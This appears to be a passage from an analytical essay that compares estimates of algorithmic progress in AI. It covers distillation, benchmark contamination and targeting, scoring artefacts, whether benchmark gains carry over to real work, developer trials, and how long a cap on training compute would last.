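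Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a stronger teacher, is an extreme form of better data. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token the writer chose.

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and that training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Whether this was a large efficiency gain depends on how much of BERT's training compute we count toward DistilBERT's. The table sets BERT's training compute at 100 units.

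| Treatment of BERT's compute | Compute charged to DistilBERT | Saving compared with training BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3 | 33× |
| Shared equally among 100 students | 4 | 25× |
| Shared equally among 10 students | 13 | 7.7× |
| Charged in full to one student | 103 | None (3% more compute) |

Even 33× is somewhat too high as a measure of efficiency, because DistilBERT reaches only 97% of BERT's performance, and training a model to that level with BERT's own recipe would have taken less than the full 100 units.

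How much of the teacher's training compute to count depends on how the developer got the teacher and what else the teacher is used for. A small company that downloads a free model to use as a teacher pays nothing for its training, so it can ignore that compute. A laboratory that trains a teacher only to make one student should count all of it. If the laboratory also sells access to the teacher or uses it to make many students, counting part of the compute makes sense.

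The usual estimates of training compute correspond to the first row of the table. If the first model on one of Scher's lines learned without a teacher and the last learned from one with the same compute saving as DistilBERT, the 33× would contribute about 4× a year to a line covering two and a half years. Multiplied by 3× a year from other improvements, that makes 12× a year, not far below Scher's median of 16×. Over eight months, the same 33× would appear as about 190× a year.

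DistilBERT may be an unusually favourable case, and the calculation assumes that only the model at the end of the line was distilled. If both models on a line were distilled, the benefit would largely cancel out. One of Byrnes's commenters makes the same argument about distillation in general, saying that it gave small models a one-time boost and that they have since improved only as fast as the large models they are distilled from.

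Byrnes replies that this is enough to keep costs falling. Suppose one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The second student loses more of its teacher's ability but starts from a better teacher, so the two might get the same scores. As teachers improve, smaller and smaller students can reach a given score.

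The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size, and it can distort estimates of efficiency. Teachers improve partly because developers train them with more compute. If estimates for the students leave out that compute, some of the growth in the largest training runs looks like a fall in the compute that small models need. The threshold method would then show algorithmic progress even if training recipes stayed the same and only the teachers grew.

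### Whether to leave distilled models out

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the main analysis in their 2025 study because they were measuring how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and a teacher's compute would distort that relationship. But they concede that they can't always tell which models to exclude. Developers rarely disclose distillation, and many recent models learned from some synthetic text, with no obvious threshold for how much should rule a model out.

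In the MIRI study, Scher calls the exclusion "unprincipled" for measuring catch-up progress. Someone trying to match last year's best model will naturally use existing models to write training data, or even to help with the engineering, so excluding the resulting models leaves out a main method of catching up. He accepts that access to teacher models isn't guaranteed, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

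When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back in, their central rate fell only from 6× to about 5× a year. This test is weaker than it seems because both rates come from models at the frontier of capability. Small distilled models almost never reach that frontier, so adding them could hardly change the result.

Their second set of figures is more informative because it tracks the models that were most capable for their compute, where distilled models trained with little compute should stand out. Including distilled models made little difference here too. The rate rose from 8× to 9× a year with the return to compute taken from the first Llama family, and stayed at about 4× and 30× with the returns from the other two families.

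This result may mean that distillation matters less than the DistilBERT example suggests, or that many of the supposedly undistilled models learned from a stronger model. The second explanation is quite likely, given how little developers disclose. Epoch AI also notes that some studies that try to exclude distillation and synthetic data still find very fast progress, which is a reason for caution about data as an explanation.

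### What a student can't do

Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with existing models. Loss-based estimates mostly leave it out, which is one reason Shah thinks they understate catch-up progress.

At the frontier, a student model mainly learns to imitate its teacher, so its ability is roughly limited to the teacher's. A 33× compute saving on the student therefore isn't equivalent to a 33× increase in the leading laboratory's compute. Multiplying frontier compute by a rate of algorithmic progress that includes distillation overestimates how fast the best models improve.

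This limit has exceptions. A laboratory can use an expensive model as the teacher for its next public release, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. In that case, o3's training compute would understate the compute needed to reach its level, even though o3 was a frontier model. A developer can also let the teacher reason at length and train the student to reach the same answers more quickly. The student might then outperform any earlier model that spent as little time on each question.

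Distillation also limits who can benefit from fast catch-up rates. A commenter on Scher's study argues that if models trained with little compute depend on distillation, the implications for governance are less dire, because nobody could have made those models until someone had trained a much larger one. This is only partly reassuring, since anyone can use a teacher model that has been released for download. But a group without a teacher would need more compute to train a comparable model than a catch-up rate based on distilled models predicts.

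## Contaminated tests, benchmark targeting and the choice of score

Shah doubted Scher's figures partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models for the tests, or to have trained them on the questions. Contamination means that the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data, so the model can recall answers, which is useless outside the test. Benchmark targeting means that the developer trains the model on the same kind of question, such as multiple-choice exams or school arithmetic, but not on the test itself. This gives the model some real skill. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction and calls the targeting "biased overtraining".

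### Looking for memorised answers

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced a matching set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

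The most affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on them at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn the arithmetic properly even when they have seen the test. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

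Memorisation explains only part of the drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Some of the drop may have come from developers collecting similar problems, or picking the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

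*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a drop could also come from a difference in difficulty that nobody thought to match, and proposes examining the model's internal activations as a second line of evidence. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the GSM8K problems but gives the arithmetic operators new meanings, so the solutions can't have appeared in any training data. A statistical detector flagged 21% to 78% of the original problems as familiar to four small models, and none of the altered ones. The paper concludes that only memorisation can explain this, which is too strong, because a model would assign low probability to solutions with redefined operators whether or not it had seen the originals. The flagged share also doesn't measure how many points the models gained from any contamination.

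*DCR* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately contaminated a small model, which initially scored about 5% on GSM8K. Exposure to material from the benchmark's 7,470 training problems raised its score to 13.7%, while exposure to the 1,320 test items and their answers raised it to only 12.1%. For a model this weak, practice on many similar problems seems to have helped more than seeing the test. The paper suggests that larger models may rely more on memory.

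Coding tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 real repair tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI had given GPT-5 each task and its reference fix, and let it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from little more than the task's ID.

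OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks the models remembered. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, because the hidden tests demanded details missing from the description. On one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the release notes of a later version of the software. If the model solved all 31 from memory, contamination added about 6 points to its score.

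### Practice at the kind of question

Benchmark targeting is harder to detect than contamination because there may be no copied questions to find. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes prompting models to write examples from a test's training set. GPT-3 models from davinci-001 onwards could do this for every older dataset in the study, which suggests they had seen the task, though not necessarily the test questions.

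Developers sometimes disclose that they targeted a benchmark. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mixed problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training, and checked that the GSM8K test questions were not among them. It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as something between a measure of general ability and a result of full tuning for the benchmark. Scher's lines for the lowest scores start with GPT-4, so their first model already had some of this training.

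*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the best measurement of targeting. It compares base models trained before and after November 2023, 56 in total, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Around that time, developers began to report adding instruction data to pre-training, rewriting text as questions and answers, or choosing their data mixture by its effect on benchmarks. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

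The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance to well above it. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best score at each level of compute, fell to about a sixth of its earlier size.

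Changing the question format, without any fine-tuning, also showed that the newer models were mostly better at taking multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag, newer and older models did equally well when the team scored them on the answer they gave the highest probability. When the team listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU fell to under a point when the team stopped listing the options. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain a lead that appears on other tests when the format changes.

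Read literally, the adjusted scores show almost no progress in compute efficiency. The two groups' training dates in the study are about eleven months apart on average, so even progress of 3× a year should have given the newer models a visible lead. One likely reason is that developers of newer models trained small models on very large amounts of text, which reduces the compute needed to run a model but uses more training compute than necessary. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and about a ninth of the parameters. Heavy fine-tuning may also even out real differences. When the team split the models by training language instead of date, the gaps also vanished after fine-tuning. The study is therefore strong evidence that practice raised scores, but only weak evidence that nothing else improved.

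In Mertens and colleagues' regression, the 7.5× of shared progress appeared between a period that ended in September 2023 and one that began in October 2023, with no gain afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to MMLU-Pro, which is a multiple-choice test, so some of that one-time gain may come from practice at multiple-choice questions.

### Only growing inflation speeds up the rate

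Suppose contamination or practice adds 5 points to the score of every model, old or new. A model that scores 40% would then have scored 35% without the inflation. The compute needed for a true 35% falls over time just as the compute needed for a true 40% does, so the measured rate of progress stays about the same. Inflation changes the rate only if it is larger in later models than in earlier ones.

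The slope that Mertens and colleagues found, 0.789 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, gives a rough size for the effect. If inflation grows by *b* a year in log-odds, then

measured yearly rate = true yearly rate × 10^(*b*/0.789)

Suppose a later model scores 45% but would score 40% without inflation. The inflation adds 0.205 to its log-odds, and an older model without inflation would need 10^(0.205/0.789), or about 1.8×, as much compute to score 45% as to score 40%. To raise an estimate of progress from 3× to 16× a year, inflation would have to add 0.57 to the log-odds each year. That would lift the score of a model that would otherwise get 40% to 54% after one year and 74% after two and a half.

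| Evidence | Extra points | Equivalent compute at a score of 40% | 3× a year becomes, over two and a half years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible | At most 6 | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| Newer base models' lead on MMLU | 7 | 2.3× | 4.2× |
| Largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k | 8 | 2.6× | 4.4× |
| Newer base models' lead on GSM8K | 19 | 9.4× | 7.4× |
| Needed to reach 16× a year | 34 | 66× | 16× |

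The table applies one slope to several tests, though each test has its own. The slope also varies within MMLU-Pro, where it is 0.467 for major developers' larger models and 1.096 for their smaller ones. With a slope of 0.467, 5 points correspond to 2.7×, and about 8 extra points in the first year would be enough to reach 16×. With a slope of 1.096, 5 points correspond to only 1.5×, and reaching 16× would take about 20 extra points in that year.

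Contamination alone looks too small to explain 16× a year. The drops on GSM1k are the worst cases, and the strongest models' scores barely fell. Scher's index also averaged ten tests, so even 19 extra points on one of them would add only about 2 points to the index. Contamination could more plausibly explain his shortest lines. An extra 8 points over eight months would turn 3× a year into about 12×, if the first model on the line had no inflation and the last had all 8 points.

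Targeting could explain more, because developers can practise for many tests at once. On GSM8K, it raised scores in about eleven months by more than the 14 points the calculation requires per year. But nobody has shown that the gain repeats every year, and it should shrink once all developers practise in the same way. The 2024 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned already gained little from further practice.

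Scores on newer tests can still rise quickly. OpenAI notes that the best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can't tell from those scores alone how much of the rise comes from practice and how much from general ability. Scores can also rise without any change in the model if the scaffold, the software through which models work on the tasks, improves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the test of that name "Flawed", notes a major upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026.

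### Near the floor and the ceiling

Scores near chance or near the maximum barely change with compute, so small errors in the score there become large errors in estimated compute. The table shows the effect of a score that is 2 points too high, again with the slope of 0.789 and after correcting for guessing. Ten bad questions in a test of 500 can cause an error of that size.

| True score | Score with error | Overstatement of equivalent compute |
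|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 8× |
| 10% | 12% | 1.8× |
| 50% | 52% | 1.3× |
| 90% | 92% | 2.0× |
| 97% | 99% | 26× |

Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models scored at the floor on MMLU, no better than chance, even though the largest took about 170 times as much compute to train as the smallest. A study using those scores would find that Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were far more efficient than Pythia. After the same amount of fine-tuning, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 all followed nearly the same trend.

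Floors can also make progress look slower. Ho and colleagues used a curve from 0% to 100% for the main version of their combined scale, although they note that guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. A weak model that guesses therefore gets some credit for ability it doesn't have. Since weak models are mostly older, this would shrink the measured improvement.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100% because some questions have wrong answers or unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that has not already seen the solutions might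 not score much above 84%.

The assumed ceiling makes a large difference to the estimated compute. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the withdrawal. At the slope used above, that rise corresponds to about 2.8× the compute if the ceiling is 100% and about 29× if it is 84%. Neither number is a serious estimate for this test, because the slope comes from MMLU-Pro and models that remember the fixes can pass some of the flawed tasks. But the calculation shows why thresholds near a ceiling give unstable rates.

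### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, models score at chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the tests. For example, if a ten-step problem counts as solved only when every step is right, and the chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%, the chance of solving the problem goes from 11% to 35% to 60%. Later work cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer often improves smoothly even when accuracy jumps.

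The scoring rule only partly explains the sharp improvement on MMLU. The improvement remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer and changes gradually. Training the models on the format, with 64,000 multiple-choice questions, removed it. Among the older models, scores had begun to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pre-training. After the format training, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a straight-line fit of score against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

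A small amount of practice on multiple-choice questions changed the link between loss and score, which affects measured algorithmic progress. If the link had stayed fixed, the compute saving would be the same however steep the link was. The practice cut the pre-training compute needed to score just above chance by a factor of about 23, without making the model better at predicting ordinary text. Spread over two and a half years, that is 3.5× a year, which would turn a 3× loss-based rate into more than 10×. The saving is real for someone who needs a model that answers multiple-choice questions, but for someone who cares about knowledge, most of it was already in the model and didn't show up in the old test format.

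The factor of 23 applies to fairly small base models on one test. Nearly all of Scher's models were instruction-tuned, so the first and last models on each line probably both had some training on the format. The effect is more likely to matter in comparisons of base models, or at low thresholds where older models still scored near chance.

### New tests and old models

A new test often includes tasks that developers never trained older models to do. A newer model's lead on such a test reflects both better general ability and preparation that the older model could have had for very little compute. In the MMLU comparison, three passes through the practice questions came to about 90 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 300 billion on which Pythia was trained. An old model with a low score might therefore score much higher after a little extra training.

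Whether to adapt the old model to the task before comparing it with the new one depends on the question. A study of how the compute needed for a task has fallen should adapt it, if that takes little compute, because a developer in the earlier year could have done the same if anyone had wanted that task. A study of what people could use at the time should take the old model as it was. Most benchmark-based estimates use the unadapted model because its scores are easy to find, and so they count a change in what developers aimed for as a gain in efficiency.

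In their combined scale, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them and most scores sit on the flat part of the curve. The first models to do well on these tests may therefore be rated too highly, which would make recent progress look faster than it is.

Older tests have the opposite weakness, because their questions have had more time to spread through the web and into training data. A model trained late in 2025 could have seen the questions from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, one of the ten tests in Scher's index, but no model trained in 2024 could have. A new test puts older models at a disadvantage, and as it ages it starts to inflate the scores of newer ones, so both effects push benchmark-based rates of progress upwards.

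## Which estimate tracks useful capability

One workable definition of useful capability is the share of real tasks that a model completes well enough for the people who need the work to accept it, at a price they would pay. Loss is furthest from this definition, because it gives every token of ordinary text equal weight and doesn't reflect post-training. Benchmarks are closer, but a program usually grades them instead of a person who needs the work.

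A benchmark can greatly overstate usefulness and still give the right rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the maintainers of a software project accept half of the patches that pass the automated tests, whichever model wrote them. A model that passes 60% of the time then gets 30% of its patches accepted, so the compute needed to reach either level falls at the same rate. The benchmark rate is too high only if benchmark gains from better training recipes carry over to real work less well than gains from extra compute. If they carry over half as well on a logarithmic scale, a 16× yearly gain in compute efficiency on the benchmark is a 4× gain on accepted work, and a 60× gain is about 8×.

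Measuring algorithmic progress in useful capability directly would require testing models of several sizes, trained with the same recipe, on real work. The studies of real work instead compare models or tools from different dates. They can show whether benchmark scores and usefulness are diverging, but not how much to correct estimates of how fast compute requirements fall.

### Code that passes the tests

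The clearest evidence on a single benchmark comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for the reviewers' strictness.

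Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the automated score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The rejected patches had poor style, broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a hard limit on the models, since they had only one attempt and no feedback.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score.

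The benchmark overstated the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and understated the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better.

### Combined indices and the length of tasks

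Averaging many tests reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but nearly all the tests in a combined index have answers that a computer can check. Averaging may therefore not reveal a weakness that they share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the public version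 of the assessment, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The speed-up is hard to convert into a compute rate. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for 2025 were 6× a year from better recipes and about 4.5× from more compute, or 27× together. If capability now rises 1.9 times as fast and compute still grows 4.5× a year, recipes must be improving by more than 100× a year. More likely, the return to compute that Ho and colleagues took from older Llama models no longer applies. OpenAI's figures also show a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the index from August 2025, against Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024.

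Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that models can complete inside OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. If so, describing jobs in hours makes time horizons sound closer to useful work than they are.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to the Russian report, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

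If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, these figures imply that the length at which agents succeed half the time grew from roughly 50 minutes in March to roughly 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, compared with seven months in METR's trend since 2019 and four months implied by the combined scale. Extending the same lines to 80% success, well outside the measured range, gives almost no growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This fits Naam's claim that the gap is widening, which concerns the 80% horizon, but the claim depends on how reliable a model has to be before its work is useful.

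Work that needs judgment is harder still to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models did improve at designing evaluations. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but nobody can yet convert these ratings into a yearly rate of progress.

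### Trials with working developers

Randomised trials measure usefulness more directly, by comparing how long people take with and without AI. In early 2025, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial were 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and 47 new ones were 4% faster (interval 15% faster to 9% slower).

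METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias.

Trial results depend as much on who takes part as on which model they use. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three workplace trials with 4,867 developers, in which a randomly chosen group received a simple tool that suggests code as its user types. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. Differences in the people and the work may explain why this tool appeared more useful than the chat assistants or agents in METR's first trial.

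A fixed task avoids part of the problem. In a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8× speed-up. This is close to the comparison a usefulness-based estimate needs, because only the model differs. But the pilot covers one easily scored task, and converting the 1.8× into a compute-efficiency gain would require the training compute of both models.

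Firms' output is a poorer measure of algorithmic progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after agents arrived, firms produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they closed tasks did not change significantly, and the time from submitting code to merging it rose by 49%. Chen and Stratton attribute this to human review becoming the bottleneck. If people still had to check everything, a model could become ten times more compute-efficient without changing the firms' output.

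### Gains that don't multiply

Forecasters usually multiply yearly gains, so three years at 10× become 1,000×. Vladimir Nesov objects that gains on different tasks don't combine this way. A farm that starts with 100 apples, 100 oranges and 100 pears might grow ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Its total would rise from 300 pieces of fruit to 3,000, which is 10× rather than 1,000×.

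He thinks much algorithmic progress does not last. Data filtering that helps a small model may stop helping a larger one that needs more text, and post-training aimed at this year's benchmarks adds little to next year's abilities. For the improvements that do last, he cites an experiment comparing old and new Transformer recipes in one setting, in which the combined gain was about 5× in six years, or 1.3× a year. A critic in the same discussion replied that most known improvements, including the Transformer and better balancing of model size and data, still work at larger scales.

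The objection doesn't touch every estimate equally:

- A rate measured on one fixed test over its own period is safe. When Scher finds that the compute needed for 20 points fell over two years, the first and last models really did reach the same score on the same tests.
- Extending such a rate forward is not safe, because the next gains may come on other tasks. His lines for higher scores also start later, so joining them to the lower ones would chain gains on different abilities.
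- Ho and colleagues' combined scale from 2025 is exposed, because early and recent models share few tests and the scale links them through models in between.
- The perplexity rate from 2024 is less exposed, since the texts stayed the same. But a gain that compounds on encyclopedia text can lose its relevance to what people use models for.

The choice of estimate matters most for forecasts of effective compute, because they compound a yearly rate over many years. In the Epoch AI review, Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient. He finds this hard to believe because the two designs look so similar, and suggests that better data and scale-dependent methods are the likely reasons for the high measured rates.

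### An estimate for each purpose

| Purpose | Best available estimate | Rough yearly rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon others can cheaply reproduce a capability | Cheapest model to pass a benchmark score, including distilled models | 16× to 20× | Assumes that a stronger model is available to learn from |
| How far capability would rise if compute stopped growing | Frontier models without distillation, or experiments at fixed compute | 1.6× to 6× | The low end covers small pre-training runs only |
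| How efficient pre-training has become | Loss on fixed text | 1.6× to 3× | Leaves out most gains from data and post-training |

None of these estimates measures useful capability. The benchmark-based rates come closest, because they include gains from post-training and better data, which people notice when they use a model. These rates should probably be lowered somewhat to reflect real work. Ho lowers his only slightly to account for developers tuning models to the tests, because he thinks the improvements generalise to some extent. The maintainers' review supports a reduction, but its weak trend result does not justify a rate as low as 3×.

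The second purpose in the table requires converting compute to capability. At the average return that Ho and colleagues estimated, a yearly gain of 1.6× would add about 0.08 units a year to the combined scale if compute stayed fixed. A gain of 3× would add 0.18, and 6× would add 0.30. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so progress would continue at between a seventh and a little over half its recent pace. These estimates may be too high, because a freeze on compute would probably also limit the experiments researchers use to find better methods.

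Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute, and warn that progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. This is compatible with Scher's 20× a year and Ho's 10×, because those estimates measure how fast the compute needed for a given result falls, while Mertens and colleagues ask how much of the best models' performance comes from their size.

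Their answer also depends on the models they compare. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which were released roughly 1.6 years apart. Even if recipes had improved 20× a year, compute would account for nearly two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But Llama 2 70B was not the best model of its time, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which is evidently missing from their data for that period. If compute grew at the more usual 4.5× a year, compute's share would be 58% with recipes improving 3× a year, 40% at 10× and 33% at 20×.

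### How long a compute limit lasts

Governments could use these rates to estimate how long a cap on training compute would work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and monitor large groups of AI chips. Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress. He points out that states would have to lower the limit once a dangerous model needs less compute than it allows, and that the model may eventually need so little that someone could train it on a few unmonitored chips.

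Barnett gives no figure for the limit, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a dangerous capability would take 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, that the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the largest unmonitored group of chips can manage 10²³ FLOP in a training run. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the limit covers the capability for

years = log(10²⁶/10²⁴) / log *r*

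| Yearly fall in compute needed | Legal limit stops covering the capability | Unmonitored chips suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | March 2031 | April 2033 |
| 10× | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 20× | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 60× | February 2028 | September 2028 |

At 3× a year the limit lasts a little over four years, and at 20× about a year and a half. The disagreement between Ho and Scher matters much less, since their best guesses put the date only about six months apart. Their ranges allow much larger differences. At 2× a year, the low end of both, the limit would last more than six years, and at 200×, Scher's upper end, about ten months.

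The rate for a capability that no model has yet reached is probably lower than Scher's estimate, because developers would have no stronger model to learn from. Barnett's regime would also restrict research into better training methods, because he thinks the restraint could not otherwise last more than a few months. But developers could stay under the limit and get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer.

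Underestimating the rate could also do much more harm than overestimating it. A regulator who assumes 20× when the true rate is 3× lowers the limit too far and blocks some harmless models, but can raise it later. If the regulator assumes 3× and the true rate is 20×, the limit may allow a dangerous model, and Barnett argues that states could never verify that every copy of it was gone. The faster rate is therefore the safer assumption for setting a limit, even for someone who thinks 3× is more likely.
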